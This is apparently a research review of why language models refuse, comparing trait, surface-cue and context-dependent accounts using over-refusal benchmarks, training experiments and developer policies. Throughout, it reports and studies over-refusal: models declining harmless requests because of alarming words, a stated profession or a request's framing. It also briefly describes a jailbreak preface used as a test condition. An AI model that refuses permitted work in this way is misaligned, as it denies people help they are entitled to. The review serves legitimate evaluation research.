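Defenders of the one-trait view can point out that the other two studies had only one reply or score per item, and that Zhang and colleagues' simulation showed how randomness in single replies can hide a common factor. This objection has some force against analyses of individual replies, but less against the factor analysis of the eight benchmarks, where each trait level summarises at least 200 items, which averages out most of the randomness. It also doesn't explain why extra traits predicted hidden responses better, since random variation in one reply can't help to predict another. XSafety, the multilingual study's second dataset, barely passed the test for a dominant factor, but it had both a single reply per prompt and different categories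 of harm, and either could explain the weak result.

Differences in scoring could make refusal look like either one trait or several. Stewart and colleagues passed a reply only if both judges gave it full marks, while Zhang and colleagues also accepted partial refusals that gave only general information. A strict rule counts small lapses as failures, and models may differ in the kinds of small lapses they make even if they agree about what to refuse outright. Using a separate judge for each benchmark, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did, can create factors that reflect the judges rather than the models.

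Finally, a trait can appear in the data only if the models differ on it. The models in the multilingual study came from only five developers and rarely gave unsafe replies. The 134 models in the eight-benchmark study ranged from about one billion parameters to about a trillion and came from dozens of developers, including some that release models with few restrictions. That pool was more likely to include models that are strict in one respect and lax in another. Small pools of related models are a problem for all three studies.

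A fairer comparison would give the same models direct harmful requests, requests inside scenarios, and harmless requests that resemble both, then use one judge to score ten replies to each request. If the models' refusal levels on the three sets correlated almost perfectly, with refusals of harmless requests also counted as refusals, the result would support the one-trait view, because the test could have contradicted it. On present evidence, the harmless requests seem most likely to weaken the correlation, because models that refuse harmful requests equally often can differ widely in how many harmless ones they refuse.

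## The view that refusal follows surface cues

Some models may refuse more harmless requests than others because they react more strongly to alarming words. On this view, safety training teaches a model to associate refusal with surface features of the harmful requests in its training examples, such as certain verbs or sentence patterns. Refusals should then change with the phrasing of a request and depend little on what it asks for.

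A model could easily learn to refuse based on surface cues, because harmful requests have features other than their harm, such as particular words. If nearly every training request with the word "kill" is harmful, a model can do well in training by refusing them all. Training doesn't push it to distinguish killing a person from killing time unless the data include enough harmless uses of the word.

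### Harmless questions with alarming words

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) was the first test suite designed to detect over-refusal. It contains 250 harmless questions of ten kinds, including questions that use figures of speech, ask about violence in video games, or pair an alarming verb with a harmless target, such as killing weeds. It also contains 200 harmful questions made by slightly editing the harmless ones. For example, a question about killing a Python process (stopping a computer program) becomes one about killing a person.

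With Meta's original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in a safe context such as a game. Without the system prompt, full refusals fell to 14%. GPT-4 fully refused only 16 questions (6.4%), 13 of which asked for private details of fictional characters. Röttger and colleagues attributed the failures to "lexical overfitting", meaning the models followed simple rules linking certain words to refusal. The researchers suspected that words like "killing" had appeared mostly in harmful requests during training, but Meta had not published the training data.

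Alarming words evidently made refusal more likely, but the rest of the sentence mattered too. Llama 2 fully refused 99.5% of the harmful questions and GPT-4 97.5%. These questions share much of their alarming vocabulary with the harmless ones, so a model that reacted only to that vocabulary would refuse both sets about equally often.

XSTest changes the harm and keeps the vocabulary, so it can't measure the effect of rewording a request without changing its meaning, and therefore can't separate a general wording shift from DIF. It also can't estimate random variation, because it collected only one reply to each question, at the least random setting. However, Röttger and colleagues noticed that minimal changes to a prompt could flip a reply, and that GPT-4 sometimes answered identical prompts slightly differently.

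Current models refuse very few of the harmless questions in XSTest. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026, and they refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of these questions. Refusal rates vary more on newer, harder sets. The same six models refused 15.2% to 45.2% of the harmless prompts in FalseReject and 6.2% to 32.8% of those in OR-Bench-Hard. XSTest has been public for three years, so developers may have trained on its questions or similar ones. The low rates on XSTest could mean that models have stopped reacting to the word "kill", or only that they have learned the common exceptions.

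On OR-Bench-Hard, a filter run by the provider blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, while the model itself refused 6.2%. Counting both together would mostly measure the filter's reaction to words. Refusals also depend partly on chance. Jordan took the harmless prompts each model had refused and sent them to that model four more times. Between 2% and 15% of them, depending on the model, drew both refusals and answers. *RefusalBench* (2026), a newer test of biological research prompts, runs each prompt five times.

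### One request in seven framings

*DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) reports some of the largest effects of phrasing on refusal. The benchmark asks models to deflect a claim using a rhetorical fallacy: whataboutism (pointing to someone else's wrongdoing), ad hominem (attacking the speaker) or red herring (changing the subject). It uses 80 claims, 20 of each type: true ("Tokyo is the capital of Japan"), widely accepted opinion, contested ("The United States should abolish the Electoral College") and false ("The Earth is flat").

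Kanke put every claim into 15 prompt templates, grouped into seven framings, and sampled five replies per prompt from each of four models. Of the 24,000 attempts, 23,990 produced a valid reply. Two language-model judges, which did not see the framing or the name of the model, agreed on 98.9% of the refusal labels. No human checked a sample of the labels.

DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 almost never refused. The other two models refused at these rates:

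| Framing | What the prompt says | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | deflect the claim using a named fallacy | 37.6% | 32.8% |
| Political | the same, from someone running a political campaign | 85.2% | 100.0% |
| Manipulation | the same, from someone who wants to manipulate an opponent | 66.2% | 99.9% |
| Coach | give an example, as a debate coach helping students recognise manipulation | 0.6% | 0.0% |
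| Choice | deflect the claim using any one of the three fallacies | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Unnamed | deflect the claim without engaging with it; no fallacy named | 67.5% | 2.0% |
| Unnamed, political | the same, from someone running a political campaign | 72.0% | 90.8% |

GPT-5.5 went from never refusing to always refusing on the same 80 claims. Each figure in the first four rows is based on about 1,200 replies, so a change this large can't be due to chance.

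The claims themselves seemed to matter much less. Averaged over all models and prompts, the refusal rate for a single claim ranged from 19.3% to 30.3%. The averages for the four types of claim were even closer together, at 27.1% for true claims, 24.7% for accepted opinions, 23.2% for contested claims and 25.5% for false ones.

Kanke used an equivalence test to support the conclusion that the type of claim hardly matters. An ordinary significance test can't support this, because it may fail to find a difference simply for lack of data. For an equivalence test, the researcher first chooses a difference they consider negligible, here 5 percentage points. The test then checks two hypotheses, that the true difference is at least 5 points in one direction and that it is at least 5 points in the other. If the test rejects both, the true difference is probably smaller than 5 points. Kanke's test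 rejected both for the four types of claim.

The four-model averages include two models that almost never refuse, which roughly halves every difference. In Claude and GPT-5.5 alone, the spread across claims must be about 22 points, not 11. Claude refused 54.3% of the time on true claims and 38.7% on contested ones, a gap of 15.6 points. Divided among four models, that gap comes to 3.9 points, which is the entire difference between true and contested claims in the overall averages. In a few replies, Claude also declined to deflect from a claim because the claim was true. The equivalence result therefore holds for the four models as a group but not for Claude.

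Framing still had a much larger effect than the claims did. However, the claims differed in subject and truth but not obviously in how much harm a deflection would do, so a model that refused strictly according to harm might treat a fallacy about the capital of Japan much like one about the Electoral College. To show that models ignore content, a study would need requests that differ in harm.

The framings also change more than the wording. Someone who wants material "for a political campaign", or "to manipulate" an opponent, has a different purpose from a coach who wants to teach students to recognise the fallacy. A thoughtful person might help the coach and refuse the manipulator. The replies differed too. Under the coach framing, at least 89% of each model's replies named the fallacy they contained, as teaching material would. Kanke concedes that the framings "jointly vary role, output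 format, target naming, and stated intent", and attributes the effect to the structure of the request as a whole. The question of whether a new purpose makes a new request belongs to the view that refusal should vary with context.

A narrower comparison in the same data avoids most of this problem. In the direct framing, both Claude and GPT-5.5 refused most ad hominem requests and accepted most of the others. The choice framing names the same fictional opponent and also states no purpose, yet Claude refused fewer than 1% of those prompts and chose ad hominem more often than any other fallacy. It wrote the kind of attack it usually refused to write when asked for it by name. The comparison is imperfect because the choice prompts don't require a personal attack. Claude also added disclaimers that undercut the fallacy in 75.5% of these replies, so it may have expressed some of its reluctance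 that way instead of by refusing.

The difference between fallacies in the direct framing disappears in the coach framing. This could be because the framing affects some items more than others, as in DIF, but a general shift could produce the same percentages. Suppose that in the direct framing a model refuses 98% of ad hominem requests and 2% of whataboutism requests, which is +4 and −4 in log-odds. A shift of 8 towards refusal would bring both to 98% or more, and a shift of 8 away from it would bring both to 2% or less. In the unnamed framing, Claude refused more than in the direct framing and GPT-5.5 refused far less. A shift common to all models can't move two models in opposite directions, so the framing must also have changed how strict the models are relative to each other (δ in the earlier formula).

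DeflectBench collects five replies per prompt, so it can separate random variation from the effect of a framing. Because every claim appears in every framing, the data could also show whether framing affects replies to some claims more than others, but Kanke does not report this. A DIF test across models would need many more than the four models tested.

### What training attaches to refusal

Changing the training data is a more direct way to test where the cues come from. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, define a refusal trigger as what remains of a harmful training request after the harmful part is removed. To extract triggers, they had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful request, then rewrite the request to keep those events without the harm. As a check, they sent the rewrite back to GPT-4o and repeated the extraction if it did not answer.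 One training request was about how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents from an office. The trigger extracted from it was about how to access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents from an office "legally and securely".

Xue and colleagues then trained small open models to refuse the harmful requests, while also training them to answer harmless ones. GPT-4o rewrote the triggers at three levels, each further from the original. A version of Llama 3 without its usual safety restrictions refused the following shares before and after this training, in the condition that gave refusals a fifth of the weight:

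| Version of the trigger | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.6% | 71.4% |
| Level 1: same people, things and actions in new words | 3.2% | 70.6% |
| Level 2: one element may be dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% |
| Level 3: any number may be dropped | 2.0% | 45.4% |

Training on refusals clearly caused over-refusal here, especially for requests that resembled the training examples. But the result doesn't fit the surface-cue view well, because refusals fell by less than one point when the Level 1 rewrites changed the words and kept the content. They fell substantially only when the rewrites dropped content. The model seems to have learned to refuse requests about filing cabinets and office documents, however people phrase them. That rule is poor because it ignores whether anyone would be harmed, but it doesn't depend on a surface cue.

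Xue and colleagues also examined the internal representations of a version of Llama 2 trained only on refusals. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, and texts it processes in similar ways tend to get similar lists. The team compared these representations for the triggers and for harmless questions from the Koala dialogue dataset. The questions the model refused were closer to their nearest triggers than the questions it answered were to theirs. The team argues that training linked refusal to everything in the harmful requests, including the harmless parts, so the link extends to other requests with similar representations.

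This evidence is weaker than it looks. The refused questions could lie near the triggers simply because the model was about to refuse both. It refused about 95% of the triggers, and the team used representations from the later layers, which may already reflect that a refusal is coming. Comparing the representations from before the safety training would help to rule out this explanation.

Xue and colleagues propose training the model to answer the triggers. The harmless half of the training data is usually Alpaca, a general set of about 22,000 instructions, which they replaced with 248 samples made from triggers. In Llama 3, this lowered the refusal rate from 57% to 21% on Koala questions and from nearly 100% to 59% on OR-Bench-Hard. Samples made from the more distant rewrites left Koala refusals at 55% and 60%, so a close match to the harmful data seems to matter.

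The remedy made the model somewhat less safe. It complied with 8.0% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, up from 1.4% with Alpaca. In a version trained by reinforcement learning, compliance rose from 8% to 25%. The comparison also makes the remedy look better than it is, because the Alpaca-trained Llama 3 model refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems. Those problems have little in common with harmful requests, so that model had apparently learned to refuse almost anything.

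These experiments measure average shifts across a set of triggers. They don't show whether some triggers shifted more than others, which would be DIF, and they include no repeated replies for estimating random variation. The team also identified refusals by text matching. When Jordan tried a text-matching method on GPT-5 mini's replies, it classed 32.8% of them as refusals, while judges classed 20.9% as refusals.

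### The form of the training refusals

The wording of the refusals in the training data also appears to matter. A typical training refusal starts with a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and then gives a reason. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained four models on the same 256 harmful requests and 1,024 ordinary instructions, and changed only the form of the refusals. For Llama 3.1 8B, they report these results on XSTest's harmless questions and on MaliciousInstruct, a set of harmful requests:

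| Form of the training refusals | Harmless questions answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock statement, then reason | 39% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44% | 4% |
| One of 15 varied statements, then reason | 55% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 6% |
| Reason only, naming the requested act | 80% | 5% |

Removing the stock statement nearly doubled the share of harmless questions that the model answered, but made it slightly less safe. The thank-you opening has nothing to do with refusing, yet it caused almost as much over-refusal as the apology, so the problem seems to be the fixed opening itself. A model can learn to produce the same few words whenever a request looks a certain way, and Kim and Kim think this repetition encourages it to rely on superficial features. Reasons that name the requested act may work better because the model has to connect each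 refusal to what the person asked for.

In another experiment, they tested the link to individual words, using "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". They trained five versions of the model, one for each word, on the same 256 harmful requests. The training refusals included the stock statement only when the request contained that version's word, as about 51 requests did. The other refusals gave only a reason. They then asked each version 50 harmless questions for each of the five words.

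For every word, the version with stock statements attached to that word answered the fewest questions containing it. The "steal" version, for example, answered 52% of the harmless questions about stealing, while the other four answered between 64% and 70%. On average, a version's answer rate on questions with its own word was 11 percentage points lower than the other versions' rate. If the versions did not differ, all five words would line up this way only once in 120 times. All five versions also answered fewer questions about money than the version trained on reasons alone, so there was a less specific effect as well.

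This is probably the best evidence for the surface-cue view. The harmful requests were the same in every version, so the difference must come from which words accompanied the stock statement. This study also comes closest to detecting DIF, since a specific group of items became easier to refuse relative to the others. However, the groups compared are versions of one model, not different wordings of the same request. The team also reports only one deterministic reply per question, so the data don't show how much the results would vary with another training run or more random sampling. The models are also small and had brief safety training, while the developers of leading models use far more data and several kinds of training.

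### Paraphrases of harmless requests

If refusals depend on surface cues, a model should often answer one phrasing of a request and refuse another. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) call this semantic confusion in *When Safety Blocks Sense* (since retitled *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*). They took 2,000 harmless prompts from existing over-refusal tests and generated five rewrites of each, some with softer or harsher keywords. Each rewrite had to score at least 0.60 for similarity of meaning to the original, differ enough from it in characters, and pass an automatic safety check.

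For each refused prompt, they found the five most similar prompts that the model had answered and scored each pair:

confusion score = 0.4 × token drift + 0.1 × probability shift + 0.5 × perplexity contrast

Token drift is the average difference between the model's representations of the words in the two prompts. Probability shift is the difference in the probability the model assigned to each successive word. Perplexity contrast is the difference in how predictable the prompts as a whole were to the model, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The three measures of confusion summarise these scores.

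- The Confusion Index of a refused prompt is its average score over the five answered neighbours, and a model's index is the average over all its refused prompts.
- The Confusion Rate is the share of refused prompts with an index of at least 0.75.
- The Confusion Depth is the standard deviation of the index across refused prompts. A low value means that confusion is spread evenly, and a high one that it is concentrated in certain prompts.

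By these measures, stricter models are not always more inconsistent. Qwen 3 refused harmless prompts more often than Qwen 2.5 but had a lower Confusion Rate, close to zero. OpenAI's o3 was also relatively strict but had a lower Confusion Rate than the Llama 2 models' 48% to 50%. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused at similar rates but had very different Confusion Rates. If models became stricter only by reacting to more surface cues, the stricter ones should contradict themselves more.

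The measures are difficult to interpret, however. A contradiction is most serious when the refused and answered prompts are nearly identical, but the score rises as the model processes the two prompts more differently. A model that refused only prompts unlike anything it answered could therefore get a high score. The five neighbours can also come from anywhere in the dataset, so they may be different requests rather than paraphrases. Even within a set of paraphrases, a similarity of 0.60 is only weak evidence that the intent is the same. The share of paraphrase sets that contain both refusals and answers would be easier to interpret.

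One comparison within the data tests the effect of risky wording more directly. Among rewrites that kept the original's meaning but few of its words, Mistral 7B refused 18 of the 183 that looked risky (9.8%) and 11 of the 171 that looked safe (6.4%). The difference is in the direction the surface-cue view predicts, but with so few refusals it could easily be due to chance.

The study can't separate the three sources of inconsistency. It doesn't estimate how much each kind of rewrite raises refusals in general, or test whether rewriting affects some requests unusually among equally strict models. It also collected only one reply to each prompt, at the least random setting, so it can't measure how often the same wording would lead to different decisions.

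### Personas, tasks and answer formats

*No for Some, Yes for Others* compares the effect of wording with that of other influences. The researchers asked 16 open-weight models how people of 15 descriptions, such as "a Muslim person" or "a woman", would label a text. The tasks involved judging politeness, offensiveness, or the logical relation between two sentences. There were too many combinations of persona and prompt wording to test them all, so each text appeared in ten chosen at random.

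The team ranked the factors by how much the refusal rate changed, on average, when one factor was held fixed. The choice of model mattered most, followed by the task, the persona and finally the wording. The team concludes that earlier work probably overestimated the effect of personas. Models refused more when the task involved sensitive material, with average refusal rates of 1.4% for the logic task and 14.7% for the offensiveness task. This difference is evidence against the idea that content hardly matters.

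But the low rank of wording is not strong evidence that models ignore surface cues. The three phrasings were bland, such as "Label this text as…" and "Classify the following text as…", and none added or removed alarming words. The ranking also averages over many models that hardly ever refused.

The answer format, which counts as part of the wording in the ranking, had a very large effect on some of the other models. On the offensiveness task, Qwen 1.5 32B refused 52% of prompts that let it explain its answer, and 17% of prompts across all three formats. Each format made up about a third of the prompts, so the model must have refused almost none of those that told it to reply only with a label. The same is true of Gemma 2 9B, for which the figures were 40% and 13%. Both models also refused almost none of the prompts that lacked a persona. Adding a persona arguably changes the request, because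 the model is asked to rate the text as a particular kind of person would, but the format changed only how the model could answer.

The study's regression gives each model, task, persona and wording a single effect, so it estimates only general shifts. It has no terms for combinations, such as one format affecting one model or one text more than the rest, so it can't detect differential item functioning (DIF). The researchers also used the least random setting, so the study can't estimate random variation. They detected refusals from their opening words, which may miss refusals that begin in an unusual way.

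## The view that refusal should vary with context

Some of the inconsistency described in the previous section may be correct behaviour. A good refusal policy takes account of why someone is asking, who will read the answer and what they want, so a model that follows one will answer some versions of a request and refuse others. A pharmacist, for example, should respond differently to a question about dangerous doses depending on whether it comes from a nurse, a child or a man who has just threatened his wife.

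The argument is strongest for requests that most people make for innocent reasons and a few make while stating a harmful purpose. A model that ignores context must either help the people who have said they mean harm or turn away the innocent majority. Only a policy that varies with context can avoid both mistakes. A test that scores every change of answer as an error would rank such a policy below one that refuses everything.

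### What developers publish about context

The Model Spec, in which OpenAI (2025) describes how its models should behave, gives two examples of how refusal should depend on context. If a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, the model should calculate it and add a note about safety. If a user wants help building such a bomb and asks for the volume to buy enough explosives, the model should refuse, although the calculation is the same.

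Any school textbook gives the formula, so this refusal can't prevent much harm. OpenAI's reason for it is that helping would be "an implicit endorsement of the illicit behavior". Likely harm therefore can't be the only test of whether two requests deserve the same answer, because under OpenAI's rules a stated purpose can matter even when it barely changes what the user could do with the reply.

OpenAI tells its models to assume good intentions and comply when a request's purpose is unclear, unless another rule forbids it. The models should never ask users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. They also should not refuse just because a request mentions a bomb, which is the kind of reaction to alarming words that over-refusal tests measure.

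The same stated purpose can justify a request on one topic but not on another. OpenAI allows gore in scientific or historical contexts, but forbids a precise recipe for methamphetamine in any context. There is some reason to believe stated bad purposes more readily than good ones, since people who want a drug recipe have an incentive to claim to be historians, while hardly anyone gains by pretending to want a bomb.

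What a model should refuse also depends on its audience and setting. A business that builds a recipe assistant can have it decline questions about sport. In December 2025 OpenAI added separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, announced in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). The quotations and examples here come from the October 2025 version of the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a further update on August 18, 2026, and none of the main changes listed there concerns stated intent.

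Anthropic relies more on judgement. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that its models need to "apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules" to cope with new situations. The company set out its principles in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), where it also notes that some of its models for specialised uses don't fully fit them. This policy makes it almost certain that answers will vary with context. It also makes the variation harder to check, because a broad principle supports fewer definite predictions than a specific rule, such as one about bombs.

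### When two requests are equivalent

The earlier definition of measurement invariance does not determine which conditions a researcher should test. For changes to a request, it becomes

P(refuse | θ, x) = P(refuse | θ, t(x)) for every t in T

Here x is a request, t(x) is the request after some change, and T is the set of changes that should not matter. Invariance is always relative to T. No statistical method can supply T, because choosing it means deciding which changes a good policy would ignore.

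This view implies that two requests are equivalent if a complete answer to each would give the user the same thing and both provide the same information about purpose, audience and setting. There is then no good reason for a model to refuse only one of them.

A relevant change, on the other hand, creates a new item, which can have its own difficulty. The bomb question is easier to refuse when it includes a stated plan. If the plan makes every model more likely to refuse, in line with that model's general strictness, refusal can still be a single trait. So the context view conflicts with the one-trait view only when models react differently to the same context in ways their general strictness doesn't explain.

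The filing-cabinet request shows how changes fall into three groups. The starting version is "How do I pick the lock on a filing cabinet?"

| Change | The request after the change | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | "how do i pik the lock on a fileing cabinet" | Irrelevant |
| Grammar | "What are the steps for picking a filing cabinet's lock?" | Irrelevant |
| Synonyms | "How do I open a filing cabinet's lock without its key?" | Irrelevant |
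| Stated intent | The same question, from someone who wants to read a colleague's medical records | Relevant |
| Kind of output | "Why are the locks on filing cabinets so easy to pick?" | Relevant |
| Setting | The same question, inside a homework tutor for children | Relevant |
| Claimed profession | "I'm a locksmith", followed by the same question | Disputed |
| Language | The same question in Swahili | Disputed |
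| Register | The same question in teenage slang | Disputed |

A model that refused requests because of which synonym they used would refuse many honest people. Thieves may prefer certain words, but word choice is only weak evidence of intent. OpenAI's rule about merely mentioning a bomb supports the same conclusion.

A claimed profession is harder to classify, because its value as evidence depends on how models respond to it. Suppose 1,000 people ask the filing-cabinet question, and 20 of them are thieves. If 100 honest locksmiths mention their job and 2 thieves pretend to be locksmiths, 2 of the 102 claims are false, or about 2%. Thieves are about as common among people who make no claim, so the claim is not evidence of intent. Now suppose that models start to answer only locksmiths, and all 20 thieves learn to say they are locksmiths. Then 20 of the 120 claims are false, or about 17%, so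 the models' trust in the claim has turned it into a warning sign.

OpenAI uses similar reasoning about political persuasion. In one of its examples, a man gives his age, mentions his two daughters and asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. OpenAI says the model should offer general arguments without tailoring them to him, because anyone could pose as the person they wanted to manipulate.

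Language and register are disputed for a different reason. They are rough guides to things that do matter, such as which law applies and how old the user is. Laws differ between countries, but a question in Swahili doesn't reveal which country's law applies. Slang may suggest that the user is a teenager, and OpenAI has special principles for teenagers. But many adults use slang too, and a model that became stricter whenever it saw slang would penalise them for how they write.

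### Who decides, and how raters could check

At present, developers mostly decide. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority, so some of its rules can't be overridden, businesses that build on its models can change others, and users can change many of the rest. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI that more people can understand and help shape, but it still writes the rules. A researcher who takes T from a developer's rules, rather than from a panel of the public, measures how faithfully a model follows that developer's policy. Comparing developers requires a single T for all of them.

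People can at least check whether a reply follows a given policy. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that cover the text-related rules of OpenAI's Model Spec, each with a short rubric that defines compliance. To check the rubrics, the team wrote sample replies, had people label them as compliant or not, and reviewed every case where applying the rubric gave a different result. A language model then graded the real replies. Compliance among OpenAI's models ranged from 72% (GPT-4o) to 89% (GPT-5 Thinking). The rules cover much more than refusal, and the prompts are not weighted by importance. Still, these models depart from their own developer's policy fairly often, so someone who thinks refusal should vary with context can't assume that any particular variation is intended.

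Judging whether two requests are equivalent is a different task, and the raters should do it before they see any replies. For each pair, they could answer three questions.

- Would a complete answer to one request also be a complete answer to the other?
- Does either request give more reason to suspect a harmful purpose?
- Does either suggest a different audience or setting?

Raters would probably agree that the misspelt filing-cabinet question is equivalent to the original and that the one about a colleague's medical records is not. They would probably disagree about the locksmith version. A study could treat a pair as equivalent if, say, nine out of ten raters agree that it is, and report results for disputed pairs separately, because including them in an overall consistency score would hide the disagreement. The panel should include native speakers of each language and people who know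 the subject, since a lawyer may recognise an ordinary professional question that others would mistake for a plan to commit a crime.

### What models do when the context changes

The clearest evidence that models respond to a relevant change comes from changing the kind of output requested. Jordan took 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send, and had them rewritten as requests for an explanation of the same topic. He sent each new version four times, and models answered 263 of the 265 every time.

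The original requests were borderline, since the same model had both refused and answered each one. Jordan estimated that only about 29 would have drawn four answers by luck if the rewriting had made no difference. A model that refused whole topics would have kept refusing, so this result fits the context view well. The change was relevant by the criterion above, because an explanation of why a lock is weak gives the user something different from instructions for opening it. OpenAI similarly allows neutral facts about dangerous subjects but not detailed steps. However, Jordan did not test rewrites that changed the words but kept the kind of output, so some of the refusals might have disappeared with any new wording.

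A claimed profession had an effect that is much harder to defend. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, tested four small open models that a court or law firm could run on its own computers. They used 1,000 harmless prompts from OR-Bench about violence, sex, crime and similar subjects. Each model received every prompt alone, after a statement that the user was a defence lawyer, and after a statement that the user was legal counsel at a national supreme court. The team also tried a jailbreak, a preface that tells the model to ignore its usual restrictions. The models refused these shares of the English prompts:

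| Model | No preface | Defence lawyer | Supreme court | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% | 11.1% | 13.2% | 27.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10.7% | 15.2% | 21.8% | 9.3% |
| Apertus 8B | 5.6% | 14.3% | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.2% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 3.1% |

Stating a legal role raised refusals in three of the four models and barely affected Qwen 3. Kucherenko and colleagues report increases of 2 to 20 times in their abstract, but the English refusal rates for those three models rose by only 1.4 to 2.6 times. Some increases in other languages were far larger. When the user claimed to work for a supreme court, Apertus's refusal rate rose from 1.4% to 25.1% in French, but only from 1.9% to 3.5% in German. On paragraphs from real Swiss criminal judgments in English, the same claim raised Llama's refusal rate from 19% to 69%, while Gemma and Qwen refused almost none either way.

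The team also reworded the statements about the user's role and tried them on the prompts about sex. Refusals were still much more common than without a preface, so the effect does not depend on one exact sentence. But the wording did change the number of refusals. Apertus refused 34 of 200 prompts with the original lawyer statement and 57 with the paraphrase.

A claim to be a lawyer belongs in the disputed group because the model can't verify it. But the dispute is over whether such a claim should make a model more willing to help or make no difference. It is hard to think of a good policy under which a harmless question becomes less acceptable because a lawyer asks it. Gemma and Apertus refused more after a polite statement of profession than after an open attempt to remove their restrictions. Models could reasonably be wary of false claims of authority, which are a common trick, but a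 model guarding against tricks should refuse more after the open attempt. The team never tested a preface about an unrelated job, such as gardening, so any personal introduction might raise refusals in these models, whether or not it mentions a legal role.

The last case falls between a relevant change and an irrelevant one. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, asked models to recommend doctors, hospitals, nursing homes, financial advisory firms and restaurants in American cities. The open model gpt-oss-120b answered nine versions of each question, three times per city. It never refused the version that asked it to "list a few well-regarded options". When asked which provider it would pick for a family member, or which it would trust most, it refused 64% to 84% of the time for doctors and nursing homes. With about 300 replies per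 version for each kind of provider, the gap is too large to be due to chance. A commercial model in the same study rarely refused.

Choosing a doctor for someone's mother is closer to personal advice than listing doctors is, and OpenAI asks its models to give information on medical and financial matters but leave definitive advice to licensed professionals. However, every version of the question about doctors ended with the same instruction to reply with a numbered list of names and practices, so the users wanted nearly the same thing in each case.

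The model also had a good reason to decline, which was that it didn't know any suitable doctors. It had no access to the web, and only 4% of the doctors it named matched a real clinician in the right city, apparently by coincidence. That reason applied just as much to the list, which it never refused to provide. The refusals may well have been wiser than the answers, but the difference between them was not. (Ibrahim and Zaki counted phrases such as "I don't have access" as refusals, so some of these replies were statements of inability.)

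While preparing the study, they found an even closer pair of wordings. An instruction to name "individual doctors only, not practices" raised refusals from 22 out of 108 to between 61 and 68. Asking for a numbered list with each doctor's full name did not raise them, although it requests the same information. The difference between these two wordings is irrelevant by the criterion above, or nearly so.

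### Stable profiles in people

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether behaviour that varies with the situation is evidence against traits. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed studies of behaviour in different situations and found that a measure of a trait such as honesty rarely correlated above about 0.30 with behaviour in a particular situation. For example, a child who cheats on a test may be honest about money. Many readers concluded that personality traits hardly exist.

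Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that single actions are unreliable for the same reason that single test questions are. When he averaged people's behaviour over many days, the averages were highly stable. Under the Spearman-Brown formula from earlier, if behaviour on one occasion correlates at 0.2 with behaviour on another, averages over 14 occasions will correlate at about 0.78. Zhang and colleagues used the same approach with language models when they took ten replies per prompt in their multilingual study.

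Averaging removes chance variation, but it also removes any regular differences between situations. A model that refuses when users state a harmful purpose and answers otherwise could have the same average as one that refuses half of all requests at random, though most people would much prefer the first model.

Mischel and Yuichi Shoda (1995) proposed that the way a person's behaviour varies across situations is itself a stable part of personality. They drew on observations of children at a summer camp, where two children might be equally aggressive overall, but one would lash out when other children teased him and the other when an adult warned him. These if-then profiles tended to recur when the same situations came up again.

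### Testing a profile for refusal

Researchers could look for if-then profiles in models by choosing several contexts and two separate sets of requests. They would put every request into every context, measure each model's refusal rates on the first set, and check whether the same pattern appears on the second. These invented results are for two models that both refuse 40% of requests overall:

| Context | Model A, set 1 | Model A, set 2 | Model B, set 1 | Model B, set 2 |
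|---|---|---|---|---|
| No purpose given | 20% | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Relevant profession claimed | 10% | 12% | 60% | 58% |
| Harmful purpose stated | 90% | 88% | 40% | 42% |
| Children's homework tutor | 40% | 38% | 20% | 22% |

Both models have stable profiles, and an average would show no difference between them, but only model A's profile is sensible. Model B becomes stricter when someone mentions a relevant job, but not when someone states a plan to do harm. The small legal models may have a profile a little like model B's. A stable profile shows that the variation is not random, but whether the variation is correct depends on the policy.

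Some contexts make nearly every model stricter, so a real study would have to remove these shared effects before comparing profiles. With refusal rates converted to log-odds, the profile score of model m in context s is

D = L(m, s) − L(m) − L(s) + L

L(m, s) is model m's log-odds of refusal in context s, L(m) is the model's average over contexts, L(s) is the context's average over models, and L is the average over all models and contexts. D corresponds to δ in the earlier formula for wordings, with contexts in place of wordings and all the averages set to zero. If profiles are real, a model's D scores on the first set of requests should predict its own scores on the second set better than they predict other models' scores.

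Four contexts are too few for this, because two unrelated series of four numbers can correlate at 0.9 by chance. Researchers might need ten contexts or more, and they should word each one in several ways. If a model reacts to "I'm a defence lawyer" but not to "I represent defendants in court", its profile depends on the wording rather than on the user's profession.

Critics of the context view reasonably reply that its defenders can excuse any inconsistency after the fact, which would make the view impossible to test. Every rewording changes something, and defenders can usually invent a reason why the change might matter. Ten yes-or-no features of context give 1,024 combinations, more than the number of requests in most studies, so defenders could find a different excuse for every odd refusal.

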